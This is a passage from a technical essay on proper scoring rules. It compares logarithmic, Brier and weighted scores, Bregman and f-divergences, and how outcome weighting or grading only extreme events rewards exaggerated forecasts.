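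The squared distance behind the Brier score also passes the test. The loss (p − q)²/p is analytical, depends only on the probabilities of the outcome that occurred, and vanishes at q = p. Its expectation is Σ(p − q)². Here λ is zero, which the premises allow. The Brier score itself isn't local, so the locality premise restricts very little once the loss can depend on the belief in any way.

As worded, Enßlin and colleagues' definition of locality mentions only the probability that Alice led Bob to give to what happened. If this means that the loss may not depend on her belief, no strictly proper loss can satisfy calibration, so the premises are inconsistent. The proof uses a different version of the premises, which allows too many losses.

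The result holds again, without the analytical premise, under an assumption between these two readings. The loss is assumed to be the sum of two parts, one that anyone can compute from the report and the outcome, and one that does not involve the report. The slope in y then cannot depend on x, so its values at y = x determine it everywhere. With three or more outcomes, the first part must be logarithmic, and calibration fixes the expected value of the second.

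Enßlin and colleagues still derived relative entropy from the same four requirements in the abstract of *Attention to Entropic Communication* when it appeared in *Annalen der Physik* in April 2024. Because of the gap, the four requirements as they stand give no reason to prefer relative entropy to many other divergences. Relative entropy remains a valid measure of the expected score lost through a false report under the logarithmic score.

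### Which divergences can serve as scores

A divergence measures how far a report q is from a belief p. A weather service can use one to grade forecasters only if it corresponds to a loss the service can compute. The chi-squared divergence corresponds to no such loss, as a comparison of two forecasters shows.

Suppose one forecaster says every day that the chance of a flood is 0.6, and another says 0.4. The true chance is 0.2 on half of the days and 0.5 on the other half. The service sees only reports and outcomes. It will record floods on 35% of days, just as it would if the chance were 0.35 every day. Because the reports never vary, the average difference between the forecasters' losses is the same in both cases under any scoring rule.

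Relative entropy passes this test. The first forecaster's divergence is 0.243 higher than the second's when the chance is 0.2 and equal to it when the chance is 0.5, so the average difference is 0.122. The difference is also 0.122 when the chance is always 0.35. Half the chi-squared divergence fails the test, because its differences of 0.375 and 0 average 0.188, but its difference at a constant chance of 0.35 is only 0.132. It therefore cannot be the expected extra loss of any scoring rule.

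In general, a divergence can serve as a score only if it splits into an expected loss and a term free of the report:

D(p, q) = Σ p(s) × S(q, s) − H(p)

where S(q, s) is the loss for report q and outcome s. If the rule S is proper and D is zero for an honest report, H(p) is the honest expected loss. The divergence then has a simple geometric meaning. On the graph of honest expected losses, it is the vertical gap at p between the concave surface and the plane that touches it at q.

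Mathematicians call such gaps Bregman divergences and usually write them with a convex function G, which here is −H:

D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − ∇G(q) · (p − q)

The last term is the slope of G at q multiplied by the step from q to p. Choosing G = Σ p ln p gives relative entropy, and G = Σ p² gives the squared distance.

Another large family consists of the f-divergences, which have the form

Σ p f(q/p)

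where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Relative entropy comes from f(r) = −ln r. The loss in the counterexample is ½r² − 2r + 3/2, so half the chi-squared divergence is an f-divergence too. Every strictly convex, analytic f gives a loss that meets the four premises, which is why the gap in the proof is so wide.

Relative entropy, up to a constant factor, is the only member of both families. For three or more outcomes and a function f with two derivatives, the proof is short. Shift some of the belief from one outcome to another and look at the curvature of the divergence. Each of the two outcomes contributes r² f″(r)/p to it, where r = q/p. If the divergence can serve as a score, the difference between any two reports is linear in p, so this curvature cannot depend on the report. With a third outcome to take up the slack, the report can change for one of the two outcomes and stay fixed for the other.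 So r² f″(r) must be a constant C, and

f(r) = −C ln r + a(r − 1)

The last term is a(Σq − Σp) = 0, which leaves C times the relative entropy. In the counterexample, r² f″(r) = r², which is not constant.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, prove that the result also holds for two outcomes. An earlier proof, from work on linear inverse problems, required at least five outcomes, and later proofs required at least three. For yes-or-no events, the squared gap is local and strictly proper, as the logarithmic score is, but its Bregman divergence isn't an f-divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel also state that relative entropy is the only f-divergence that corresponds to a proper scoring rule, and credit this to Imre Csiszár's 1991 work.

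A Bregman divergence need not respond sensibly when outcomes are merged. Suppose the belief about no flood, a minor flood and a major flood is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the report is (0.75, 0.15, 0.1). Both divide the probability of a flood between minor and major in the ratio 3 to 2, so learning which kind of flood occurred provides no further evidence about which distribution is right. A measure of their difference should therefore stay the same if minor and major floods become a single outcome. Relative entropy stays at 0.144 and the chi-squared divergence at 0.25, but the squared distance rises from 0.095 to 0.125, even though merging only discards detail.

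Jiao and colleagues show that, for three or more outcomes, relative entropy is the only Bregman divergence that never increases under such harmless mergers, again up to a constant factor. This supports relative entropy better than the four premises do. But someone who grades forecasts on a fixed set of outcomes may not care how merging outcomes would affect the score.

### Local losses for calibrated candidates

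Frequency calibration can also help to make a loss proper. Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, consider learning a distribution p over a huge number of outcomes, such as all English sentences up to a certain length. A learner has a candidate q and some samples from p. Local losses are attractive here because it is feasible to compute the probability of one sentence but not of all of them. But if reporting p must give a lower expected loss than reporting any other distribution, the logarithmic loss is the only local loss that qualifies.

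Haghtalab and colleagues therefore restrict the alternatives. They adapt frequency calibration from a series of forecasts to a single distribution. A candidate is calibrated if the outcomes to which it gives probability t have an average probability of t under p, for every t. This amounts to sorting the outcomes into groups and replacing each probability with the average of its group. For p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) there are five calibrated candidates:

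| Candidate | Expected linear loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the truth) | 0.620 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.640 |
| 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.665 |
| one third each | 0.667 |

Among calibrated reports, the true distribution has the lowest expected loss even under the linear loss, 1 − q(y), which normally favors exaggeration. The report (1, 0, 0) would have a lower expected loss, but it isn't calibrated, because it gives probability 1 to an outcome that happens half the time.

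The general theorem covers every loss of the form f(1/q(y)) with f strictly concave. The proof groups outcomes that have the same candidate probability t. Under p, the average of 1/p within a group is the number of outcomes divided by their total probability, which equals 1/t because the candidate is calibrated. In the second row of the table, the values of 1/p for minor and major floods are 3.33 and 5, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, so they average 4 = 1/0.25. Because f is strictly concave, the average of f(1/p) is below f(1/t) unless all the values in the group are equal. The truth therefore has a lower expected loss than any other calibrated candidate. The theorem as stated requires only a concave f, but strict concavity is necessary, because with f(z) = z all five candidates in the table have an expected loss of exactly 3.

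A learner with few samples gains little from a low expected loss, so Haghtalab and colleagues also prove stronger guarantees under further conditions on f. Let ε be the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, and N the number of outcomes. The expected extra loss is at least ε²/2 for any candidate under the logarithmic loss, and at least of order ε²/ln N for calibrated candidates under the loss ln ln(1/q). The number of samples needed to estimate the expected loss of a calibrated candidate, or to rank it below the truth, then grows with powers of ln N instead of N itself.

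Calibration improves even the logarithmic loss. A candidate that leaves out one of N equally likely outcomes has an infinite expected logarithmic loss, but a small sample will probably not contain that outcome, so the candidate will look good. A calibrated candidate cannot leave out a possible outcome, because it must give each outcome at least 1/N of its true probability. The linear loss, by contrast, fails on small samples even among calibrated candidates. A candidate far from the truth can have a good chance of scoring better than the truth unless the sample size is of order N.

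The motivating experiment by Haghtalab and colleagues shows why one might want a loss other than the logarithmic one. They fitted character trigram models, which choose each letter based on the two before it, to English vocabulary mixed with 12% French and German words. The model with the better logarithmic loss (11.25 against 12.26) used much of its capacity on the rare foreign words. The other had the better ln ln loss (2.18 against 2.22) and fitted the common English words more closely. A fitted model need not be calibrated, so the theorem does not by itself justify the choice, although Haghtalab and colleagues extend their results to approximately calibrated candidates.

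The theorem is less useful for getting honest forecasts than it seems. It covers only calibrated reports, which are group averages and so are never more extreme than the probabilities they average. This restriction rules out the exaggerated reports that make the linear loss improper. A weather service couldn't enforce the restriction without already knowing the forecaster's belief, because calibration here is defined with respect to that belief.

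## How the logarithmic and Brier scores differ

The logarithmic and Brier scores are both strictly proper, so a forecaster who can report her whole belief should give the same report under either. But the choice of score affects which of two mistaken or dishonest forecasts counts as better, and by how much.

### Forecasts that the two scores rank differently

Suppose a cautious forecaster and a bolder one give probabilities for no flood, a minor flood and a major flood, and no flood occurs.

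| Report (no flood, minor, major) | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 (cautious) | 0.693 | 0.375 |
| 0.52, 0.48, 0 (bold) | 0.654 | 0.461 |

The bold forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred (0.52 against 0.50). It does worse on the Brier score, which also depends on the probabilities given to the other outcomes. The bold forecaster's 0.48 on a minor flood, which did not occur, adds 0.48² = 0.230 to the loss, while the cautious forecaster's probabilities on the two outcomes that did not occur add 0.0625 each. For a given probability on the outcome that occurred, the Brier loss is lowest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the others.

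Over many days, both rankings can reverse. If the true probabilities are 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01, the bold forecast nearly matches them, and its expected extra Brier loss is 0.0002, against 0.106 for the cautious one. But its expected logarithmic loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a major flood, which sometimes occurs.

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, examined how much such differences matter in practice, using five years of exams from a Stanford course in decision analysis. The 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four possible answers, and the logarithmic score determined their marks. Bickel rescored them with the quadratic score, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed and a constant added. Over a whole exam of 15 questions, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of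 0.991. They could differ considerably on single questions, and on one, a tenth of the students would have dropped at least 21% in rank under the quadratic score. Under that score, a student could also have done at least as well as a classmate who gave the correct answer a higher probability. The largest such gap in probability averaged 0.06 per question.

Bickel thinks students would find this unfair and recommends the logarithmic score where rankings matter. That seems right for an exam, where only one answer is correct and the wrong ones are often equally wrong. It is less clear for flood forecasts, because of the emergency planner's objection to locality. The Brier score is a crude remedy, though, since it rewards spreading probability evenly over the outcomes that didn't happen, whether or not that was reasonable.

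With only two outcomes, the logarithmic and Brier scores always rank two forecasts of a single occasion the same way, because both improve as the probability given to what happened rises. Over a long record, they can rank forecasters differently. Suppose the chance of a major flood is 1% every day, and one forecaster always says 0.1% while another always says 3%. On a typical run of 100 days, with one flood, the forecaster who says 3% gains 3.40 on the other in logarithmic score on the day of the flood and loses 2.92 over the other 99 days, so she scores better overall. On the Brier score she gains only 0.11 on the day of the flood and loses 0.18 over the rest, so she scores worse. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite record, so whoever runs the comparison has to choose a score that suits the application.

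### Penalties for near-certain errors

The example turns on how each score treats a very small probability for something that then happens. For a yes-or-no event, the losses are:

| Probability given to what happened | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.620 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 1.960 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 1.996 |
| 0 | infinite | 2 |

Each time the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred is divided by ten, the logarithmic loss rises by 2.303, without limit. The Brier loss never exceeds 2, and it is already close to 2 when that probability is 0.01. If a flood occurs, a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance therefore gets almost the same Brier score as one who called it impossible.

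The ceiling also limits how much one bad forecast can worsen an average. Over 1,000 daily forecasts, each one adds at most 0.002 to the average Brier score, but giving zero probability to an outcome that then occurs even once makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other 999 forecasts were.

For small errors, the expected extra logarithmic loss is close to half the chi-squared divergence, ½Σ(p − q)²/p, whereas the expected extra Brier loss is Σ(p − q)² for errors of any size. Dividing by p makes the logarithmic score sensitive to rare events. Misstating the chance of a flood by one percentage point adds about 13 times as much expected logarithmic loss when the true chance is 2% as when it is 50%, but the same expected Brier loss in both cases.

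In most of the cases Bickel computed, a risk-averse forecaster hedges less under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score, even though the logarithmic score can impose an infinite loss. He scaled the scores so that a certain and correct report earns 1 and a uniform report earns 0, and gave the forecaster exponential utility, a standard model of constant risk aversion. With a risk tolerance of 10 on this scale, a forecaster who believes that a flood has a 75% chance does best to report 72.3% under the logarithmic score and 71.6% under the Brier score. The comparison depends on the scaling, and the Brier score can lead to less hedging when beliefs are close to 0 or 1.

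### Selten's case for the quadratic score

Reinhard Selten, an economist, wanted a way to compare how well competing theories predict the results of experiments. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, showed that four requirements single out the quadratic score, up to its scale and an added constant:

- Symmetry: renumbering the outcomes does not change the score.
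- Elongational invariance: adding an outcome that has probability zero does not change the score.
- Incentive compatibility: the score is strictly proper.
- Neutrality: the expected extra loss from reporting q when p is true equals the expected extra loss from reporting p when q is true.

Neutrality does most of the work, and a short argument shows why, at least for smooth scores. The divergence of a proper score is a Bregman divergence, so for two fixed reports the difference between their divergences is linear in the belief. Neutrality lets belief and report change places, so for two fixed beliefs a and b the difference must also be linear in the report q. That difference is

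D(a, q) − D(b, q) = G(a) − G(b) − ∇G(q) · (a − b)

where G is minus the honest expected loss. The slope of G is therefore linear in q, which makes G quadratic. Symmetry between the outcomes then leaves only a multiple of the squared distance Σ(p − q)², and elongational invariance makes the multiple the same for any number of outcomes.

Without the symmetry requirement, more scores qualify. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, the scores with a symmetric divergence are the kernel scores, apart from amounts that depend only on the outcome. To build one, choose a suitable distance h between outcomes and let

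loss = (average h between the actual outcome and a random draw from the report) − ½ × (average h between two random draws from the report)

Setting h = 2 for every pair of different outcomes gives the Brier score. If the flood outcomes are numbered 0, 1 and 2 and h is the difference between the numbers, the result is the continuous ranked probability score, which gives credit for near misses. Someone who accepts neutrality but thinks a minor flood is closer to a major flood than to no flood therefore has reason to reject the Brier score.

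The argument for neutrality is that if one of two theories is true and we do not know which, the score should not favour either in advance. The logarithmic score is not neutral. Suppose one theory gives a flood a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. If the 50% theory is true, the 1% theory has an expected extra logarithmic loss of 1.614 per day. If the 1% theory is true, the 50% theory has an expected extra loss of 0.637 per day. The expected extra Brier loss is 0.480 per day in both cases.

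Selten also objected that the logarithmic score is far too sensitive to small differences between small probabilities. A theory that gives an outcome probability zero and one that gives it 0.0001 may be practically the same, yet if that outcome occurs even once, the first theory gets the worst possible score and no later data can improve it. This is a serious problem when comparing theories of how people play games, as Selten wanted to do. Such a theory may exclude some moves altogether, and a single careless subject could then give it the worst possible score.

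### The reply for the logarithmic score

A defender of the logarithmic score can say that its lack of neutrality reflects a real difference in the evidence. Bickel notes that it is the only one of these rules that agrees with Bayes factors, the ratios by which data change the odds between two hypotheses. The expected extra logarithmic loss is the average rate at which evidence builds up against the false theory. If floods really happen half the time, the log odds against the 1% theory reach the equivalent of 1,000 to 1 after about four days on average. If floods happen 1% of the time, it takes about eleven days to gather the same evidence against the 50% theory, because each dry day only doubles the odds. A score that penalized both mistakes equally would not reflect this difference.

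The same reasoning supports an unlimited penalty for a forecast of zero. If a theory gives zero probability to something that happens, the Bayes factor against it is infinite, and no later success can restore its credibility. The same is true of a gambler who divides all her money among the outcomes in proportion to her forecast, at fixed odds. Each day her wealth is multiplied by the odds on the winner times the probability she gave it, so the logarithm of her wealth changes by the logarithm of those odds minus her logarithmic loss. If she puts nothing on the winner, she loses all her money and can't bet again.

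This reply works if the forecaster means zero literally. Saying that something cannot happen is a much stronger claim than saying it is very unlikely, and she could have avoided the infinite loss by reporting one in a million. But many zeros come from rounding, or from a model that nobody believes to be exact, and then an infinite loss mostly punishes careless notation. A weather service that publishes whole percentages should either use a bounded score or treat any report below, say, 0.5% as 0.5%. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic score with such a floor and a matching ceiling is still proper, but not strictly proper, because all reports beyond the same limit score the same.

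### Both scores as averages of decision losses

For yes-or-no events, the dispute becomes more concrete if one asks what people will do with the forecast. Suppose that putting out sandbags when no flood comes costs a household 1 unit, and that failing to put them out when a flood does come costs it 9. If the chance of a flood is p, the expected cost is 1 − p with sandbags and 9p without them. The household should therefore put them out if p is above 0.1.

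In general, the action threshold c is the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed flood. If we rescale the two costs to sum to 1, needless action costs c and a missed flood costs 1 − c. For this household, these costs are 0.1 and 0.9.

Now imagine many users with different thresholds, all of whom act if the reported probability q is above their own c. If there is a flood, the users with thresholds above q are unprepared. If there is none, those with thresholds below q have acted needlessly. Give each threshold a weight w(c) and add up the losses:

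loss if flood = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = q to 1

loss if no flood = ∫ c w(c) dc, from c = 0 to q

If w(c) is always 4, the integrals are 2(1 − q)² and 2q², which give the Brier score. If w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the first integral reduces to ∫ dc/c = −ln q and the second to ∫ dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − q), which give the logarithmic score.

At c = 0.5 both weights equal 4, and everywhere else the logarithmic score's weight is larger. It is 11 at c = 0.1 and 101 at c = 0.01, where it is about 25 times the Brier score's. The logarithmic score's total weight is infinite, so it is an "average" only in a loose sense. The Brier score spreads its weight evenly over probabilities, while the logarithmic score spreads it evenly over log odds. The floor suggested above for rounded reports removes the thresholds below 0.5% and above 99.5%.

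Honest reporting stays optimal under any non-negative weighting of the thresholds because it is optimal at each threshold separately. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, then by that belief a user with threshold c should act if p is above c and should not act if p is below it. An honest report leads the user to do exactly that. A false report q changes the user's decision only if c lies between p and q, and then it adds |p − c| to the expected loss. The expected extra loss from reporting q is therefore the total of |p − c| w(c) over the thresholds between p and q.

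That total also explains why the two scores disagree about the forecasters who said 0.1% and 3% when the truth was 1%. The report of 0.1% misleads users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, where the logarithmic weight is between about 100 and 1,000. The report of 3% misleads those with thresholds between 1% and 3%, a wider range where the weight is about 100 or less. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it penalizes the 3% report more. Which forecaster was better depends on whether many people would act on a chance well below 1%, as a dam operator might.

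Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) state the converse in *Weighted Brier Score* and credit it to Mark Schervish's 1989 work. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form if it gives zero loss to a forecast that is certain and correct. Such a score is strictly proper exactly when the weight is positive at almost every threshold. For smooth scores, w(c) is minus the curvature of the honest expected loss at c. Choosing a proper score for yes-or-no events therefore means choosing how much each kind of decision matters.

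### Weighted Brier scores for clinical risk models

Zhu and colleagues use this freedom to grade models that predict a patient's risk of disease. Doctors often treat patients even when the risk is low, because missing a disease is worse than treating a healthy patient. The plain Brier score gives a treatment threshold of 90% as much weight as one of 10%, although perhaps hardly any doctor would use the 90% threshold. A score based on a single threshold is too narrow, because the right threshold varies between patients. For example, a young patient might reasonably choose cancer surgery at a 10% risk of progression, and an older one only at 20%.

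They therefore let w be a probability density over thresholds, usually a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) both peak at 12.5%, the right threshold if missing a case is seven times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Beta(3,15) is narrower and suits a group of more similar patients. Beta(1,1) is flat and gives half the squared error, which Zhu and colleagues call the Brier score. To find suitable weights, they suggest showing doctors a set of patients with their estimated risks and inferring the thresholds from the doctors' treatment decisions.

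They tested the idea on a million simulated patients, half of whom had the disease. Models 1 and 2 use different biomarkers and are both perfectly frequency-calibrated. Model 3 exaggerates the risks from Model 2, raising those of at least 30% and lowering the others.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error (lower is better) | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.089 |
| Weighted by Beta(2,5) (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.076 |
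| Net benefit at a 30% threshold (higher is better) | 0.327 | 0.384 | 0.384 |

The plain Brier score does not separate Models 1 and 2. Model 2 does better on the weighted score because its biomarker distinguishes patients better at the low thresholds that matter most here. Net benefit, a common measure of the value of treating at one threshold, is unaffected by the exaggeration in Model 3 because it moves no patient's risk across the 30% threshold. The weighted score does reflect the exaggeration because it includes other thresholds.

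Zhu and colleagues argue that the weights need only be roughly right. In an example that combined data from a prostate cancer study with simulated variables, Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) gave the same ranking of the models. The rankings were different under Beta(1,1) and under Beta(4,3), which favours high thresholds. One example is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that choosing the right broad range of thresholds matters more than choosing the exact curve.

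A concentrated weight keeps honest reporting optimal but can make the incentive for it very weak for some risks. Under Beta(2,8), a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but reports 40% has an expected extra loss of 0.082. If she believes it is 90% but reports 60%, her expected extra loss is only 0.001. With the flat weight, it is 0.045 in both cases. The Beta(2,8) score is strictly proper, but it gives her almost no reason to estimate high risks carefully, even though patients may want accurate numbers for reasons other than the treatment decision.

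## What happens when the score is weighted by the outcome

Weights on decision thresholds leave the honest report optimal, but a river authority might find it simpler to weight the outcomes themselves. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave 20% to what happened loses 1.609, whether the day was dry or brought a major flood. The authority could multiply each day's loss by a weight w(y) for the importance of outcome y, say 1 for no flood, 1 for a minor flood and 5 for a major flood. The loss from a poor forecast of a major flood would then be five times as large. This gives forecasters a reason to overstate the probability of a major flood, even if the authority only wanted them to take more care in forecasting the floods that matter most.

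### Weighted entropy and weighted tests

In 1968 Belis and Guiasu proposed an entropy in which each outcome has a weight for its importance as well as a probability:

weighted entropy = −Σ w p ln p

Enßlin and colleagues trace some of the later attempts to put weights into relative entropy back to this work and to a paper by Guiasu alone. Most of the attempts amount to

weighted relative entropy = Σ w p ln(p/q)

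Both formulas fit the river authority's rule. The weighted entropy of the forecaster's belief is the weighted logarithmic loss she expects if she reports honestly. The weighted relative entropy is the additional loss she expects if she reports q instead.

Enßlin and colleagues explain why someone might want the weights. Their sender, Alice, has limited room in her message to Bob, and in some situations nothing Bob decides will make any difference to him. Details about those situations would waste space in the message, so it seems natural to give those situations a low weight.

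Economists wanted to give some outcomes more weight when comparing forecasts. An investor, for example, may care mainly about how well a model predicts heavy losses. Amisano and Giacomini (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, proposed a test for such cases. For each period, the user takes the difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the value that occurred. The user chooses the weights and can make them large for whichever range of values matters. If the average of these products is further from zero than chance would explain, the test favors one of the forecasts.

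### Why the best report is the reweighted belief

Let S(q, y) be the loss under any strictly proper scoring rule. Write W for the average weight under the forecaster's belief, Σ w p, and r for her reweighted belief, w p/W. Then

Σ p(y) w(y) S(q, y) = W × Σ r(y) S(q, y)

The left side is her expected loss under the weighted rule. The sum on the right is the loss that someone who believes r expects under the unweighted rule. Since W does not depend on the report, the same q minimizes both sides, and because S is strictly proper, only q = r does so.

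So a forecaster who believes p does best to report r, which equals p only if all the outcomes she thinks possible have the same weight. Honesty is therefore optimal for every belief only if w is constant. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) established this result for density forecasts in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, and warn that the weighted likelihood ratio test "can be hedged".

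The proof requires only that W be positive and finite, and it uses no property of the logarithm. For the logarithmic score, its result is consistent with the uniqueness proof, in which the constant C had to be the same for every outcome.

In the flood example, the forecaster's beliefs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the weights are 1, 1 and 5. The products are 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0. Dividing them by their sum, 1.8, gives the best report, which is about 0.278, 0.167 and 0.556. The forecaster believes a major flood has a 20% chance but reports 56%. She keeps the odds of no flood against a minor flood at 5 to 3, because those outcomes have equal weights, and multiplies the odds of a major flood against either of them by five.

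| Report (no flood, minor, major) | Weighted logarithmic loss | Weighted relative entropy | Weighted Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 2.317 | 0 | 1.404 |
| 0.278, 0.167, 0.556 (reweighted) | 1.766 | −0.551 | 1.056 |
| one third each | 1.978 | −0.340 | 1.200 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 2.065 | −0.252 | 1.228 |
| 0, 0, 1 | infinite | infinite | 1.600 |

The honest report does worse than the next three, including the one that spreads the probability evenly and so reflects no knowledge of the river. The Brier score fails in the same way as the logarithmic score, and the same report does best under both. Under the Brier score, the honest report scores worse than the reweighted report by W × Σ(r − p)² = 0.348.

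Under the logarithmic score, exaggerating the chance of a major flood increases the forecaster's loss by 0.588 on each day without one, but reduces it from 8.047 to 2.939 on each day with one. Since she expects a major flood on one day in five, exaggerating lowers her expected loss.

A weighted likelihood ratio test would rank these two forecasts in the wrong order. The honest forecaster's daily loss exceeds the exaggerator's by an average of 0.551, with a standard deviation of 2.28. If her beliefs are right, about 66 days of data are typically enough for the test to rate her significantly worse at the 5% level.

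### Why weighted relative entropy is not a divergence

A divergence measures how far a report is from the belief, so it is zero for an honest report and never negative. Weighted relative entropy is not a divergence, because it is zero for the honest report but −0.551 for the reweighted one, which exaggerates the belief.

The usual proof that relative entropy cannot be negative starts from ln(p/q) ≥ 1 − q/p. Multiplying by w p gives

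w p ln(p/q) ≥ w(p − q)

Without weights, the right-hand sides sum to at least zero. With weights, they sum to the average weight under the belief minus the average weight under the report, which is 1.8 − 3.22 = −1.42 for the reweighted report. A report can therefore have a negative weighted relative entropy only if it gives the important outcomes more probability, on average, than the forecaster believes they have. A report that understates the danger still scores worse than an honest one. For the report 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted relative entropy is 0.647, about seven times the ordinary relative entropy of 0.092. The weights thus increase the penalty for understating the danger, as the authority wanted, but they also reward overstating it.

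Enßlin and colleagues tried to insert weights into their derivation of relative entropy instead. They write Alice's loss as w(s) times an unknown function of two probabilities for the situation s that occurs: x, which Alice gave it, and y, which she led Bob to give it. For honesty to be optimal, the slope of this function in y must be −1/(x w(s)) at y = x, up to a constant factor. Their solution is

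ln(x/y)/w(s)

Multiplying this by w(s) cancels the weight, so the expected loss is again the ordinary relative entropy. Some signs in the published steps are wrong, but correcting them does not change the result. Enßlin and colleagues conclude that propriety is the requirement that rules out weights.

This argument has the same gap as their unweighted proof, because the condition on the slope applies only at y = x. The loss w(s)(x − y)²/x also meets their requirements, and its expectation, Σ w(p − q)², keeps the weights and is lowest at the honest report. So the argument rules out weights on relative entropy, but not weights in general.

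They also show how weighted relative entropy can mislead Bob when Alice has to simplify. Suppose she believes that a quantity s is near −1 or near 1, with equal probability and a bell-shaped peak at each value with a standard deviation of 0.5. Higher values matter more to Bob, with weights proportional to e⁴ˢ. If Alice can send only a single bell curve and chooses the one with the lowest weighted relative entropy, its center is at 2.0. Bob then thinks that s has an even chance of exceeding 2, while Alice thinks the chance is about 1%. As the weights get steeper, the center moves further from the important peak at 1.

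The best bell curve has the same mean and variance as the reweighted belief, which puts almost all its probability on one peak. The curve's variance is therefore about 0.25, so the message is confident as well as wrong. Enßlin and colleagues instead give a variance of 1.25, adding 1 for the distance between the peaks to the 0.25 for the width of each.

### Grading only the extreme events

People often weight forecasts by outcome unintentionally when they ask who saw a disaster coming. This gives disasters a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. The reweighted belief is the original belief restricted to disasters, so a forecaster's best strategy is to announce a disaster every time. If the river authority looked only at days with major floods, a forecaster who gave a major flood a probability of 1 every day would have a perfect record.

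*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and gave examples from the press. Italy tried six scientists and a government official for failing to warn the public of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter, but the scientists won their appeal in 2015. By contrast, economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior foresight.

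Leaving out the ordinary cases ranks forecasters in the same order as giving those cases a weight of zero. The average scores differ because leaving cases out divides each forecaster's total by a smaller number, but that number is the same for every forecaster.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 10,000 observations from a standard bell curve. A third of the variance comes from a component μ that a forecaster can know in advance, and the rest is unpredictable. They compared three forecasts:

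- The perfect forecast is a bell curve centered on μ, with the correct variance of two thirds.
- The unconditional forecast is always the standard bell curve and makes no use of μ.
- The extremist forecast is the perfect forecast moved up by 2.5.

The table gives average losses for all observations and for those above 1.64, which are the highest 5%. CRPS stands for continuous ranked probability score.

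| Average loss | Perfect | Unconditional | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all observations | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| CRPS, highest 5% | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| Logarithmic, all observations | 1.22 | 1.42 | 5.90 |
| Logarithmic, highest 5% | 2.30 | 3.03 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all observations but the best on the highest 5%. These observations average about 2.06, and only a third of that comes from μ. The perfect forecast is therefore centered about 1.37 too low on average, while the extremist's is centered only about 1.13 too high. An honest forecaster will usually have underestimated the most extreme events, because they are partly due to chance, which no one could have predicted.

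The effect is weaker when events are easier to predict. Lerch and colleagues show that the perfect forecast scores better even on the extreme cases if μ accounts for enough of the variance. For the logarithmic score and a shift of 2.5, the extremist scores better once more than about 61% of the variance is unpredictable. The dilemma therefore mainly affects fields such as macroeconomics and earthquake forecasting, where even the best forecasts leave much uncertainty.

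Lerch and colleagues also compared four statistical models' forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Two models predict each series from its own past (AR), and two also use the past of related series (VAR). One model of each type has fixed parameters, and the other lets its parameters and the size of the shocks vary over time. The extreme quarters, about a tenth of the total, are those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%. The table gives average logarithmic losses for forecasts one quarter ahead.

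| Model | Growth, all | Growth, lowest | Inflation, all | Inflation, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR, fixed | 1.044 | 1.626 | 0.224 | 0.484 |
| AR, time-varying | 0.833 | 2.016 | 0.047 | 0.619 |
| VAR, fixed | 1.118 | 2.072 | 0.235 | 0.424 |
| VAR, time-varying | 0.997 | 2.031 | 0.179 | 0.950 |

When all quarters count, the time-varying AR model is best for both series, and also best on the continuous ranked probability score and for forecasts four quarters ahead. In the extreme quarters, it is no longer best in any comparison. Lerch and colleagues report that the fixed AR model is then best for both series. Their figures support this for growth, but for inflation the fixed VAR model has the lowest loss in three of the four comparisons.

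In the quarters of high inflation, all four models seem to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, although the reverse is true over the whole record. Forecasts are unlikely to get worse as more information comes in, so the selection of cases has probably distorted the comparison. The rankings are weaker evidence, because they depend on about ten quarters for each series and some of the differences are tiny. On the continuous ranked probability score for growth, for instance, the fixed AR model beats the time-varying one by only 0.654 to 0.659.

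Some evidence suggests that human forecasters show the same pattern. Lerch and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang of the economists in a regular *Wall Street Journal* survey. Those who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

Selecting cases by the forecast is much safer than selecting them by the outcome. If a river authority examines all the days on which an honest forecaster with accurate beliefs said 60%, floods should have occurred on about 60% of them. The same forecaster can appear inaccurate if the authority first picks out the days with floods.

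### Class weights and inflated medical risks

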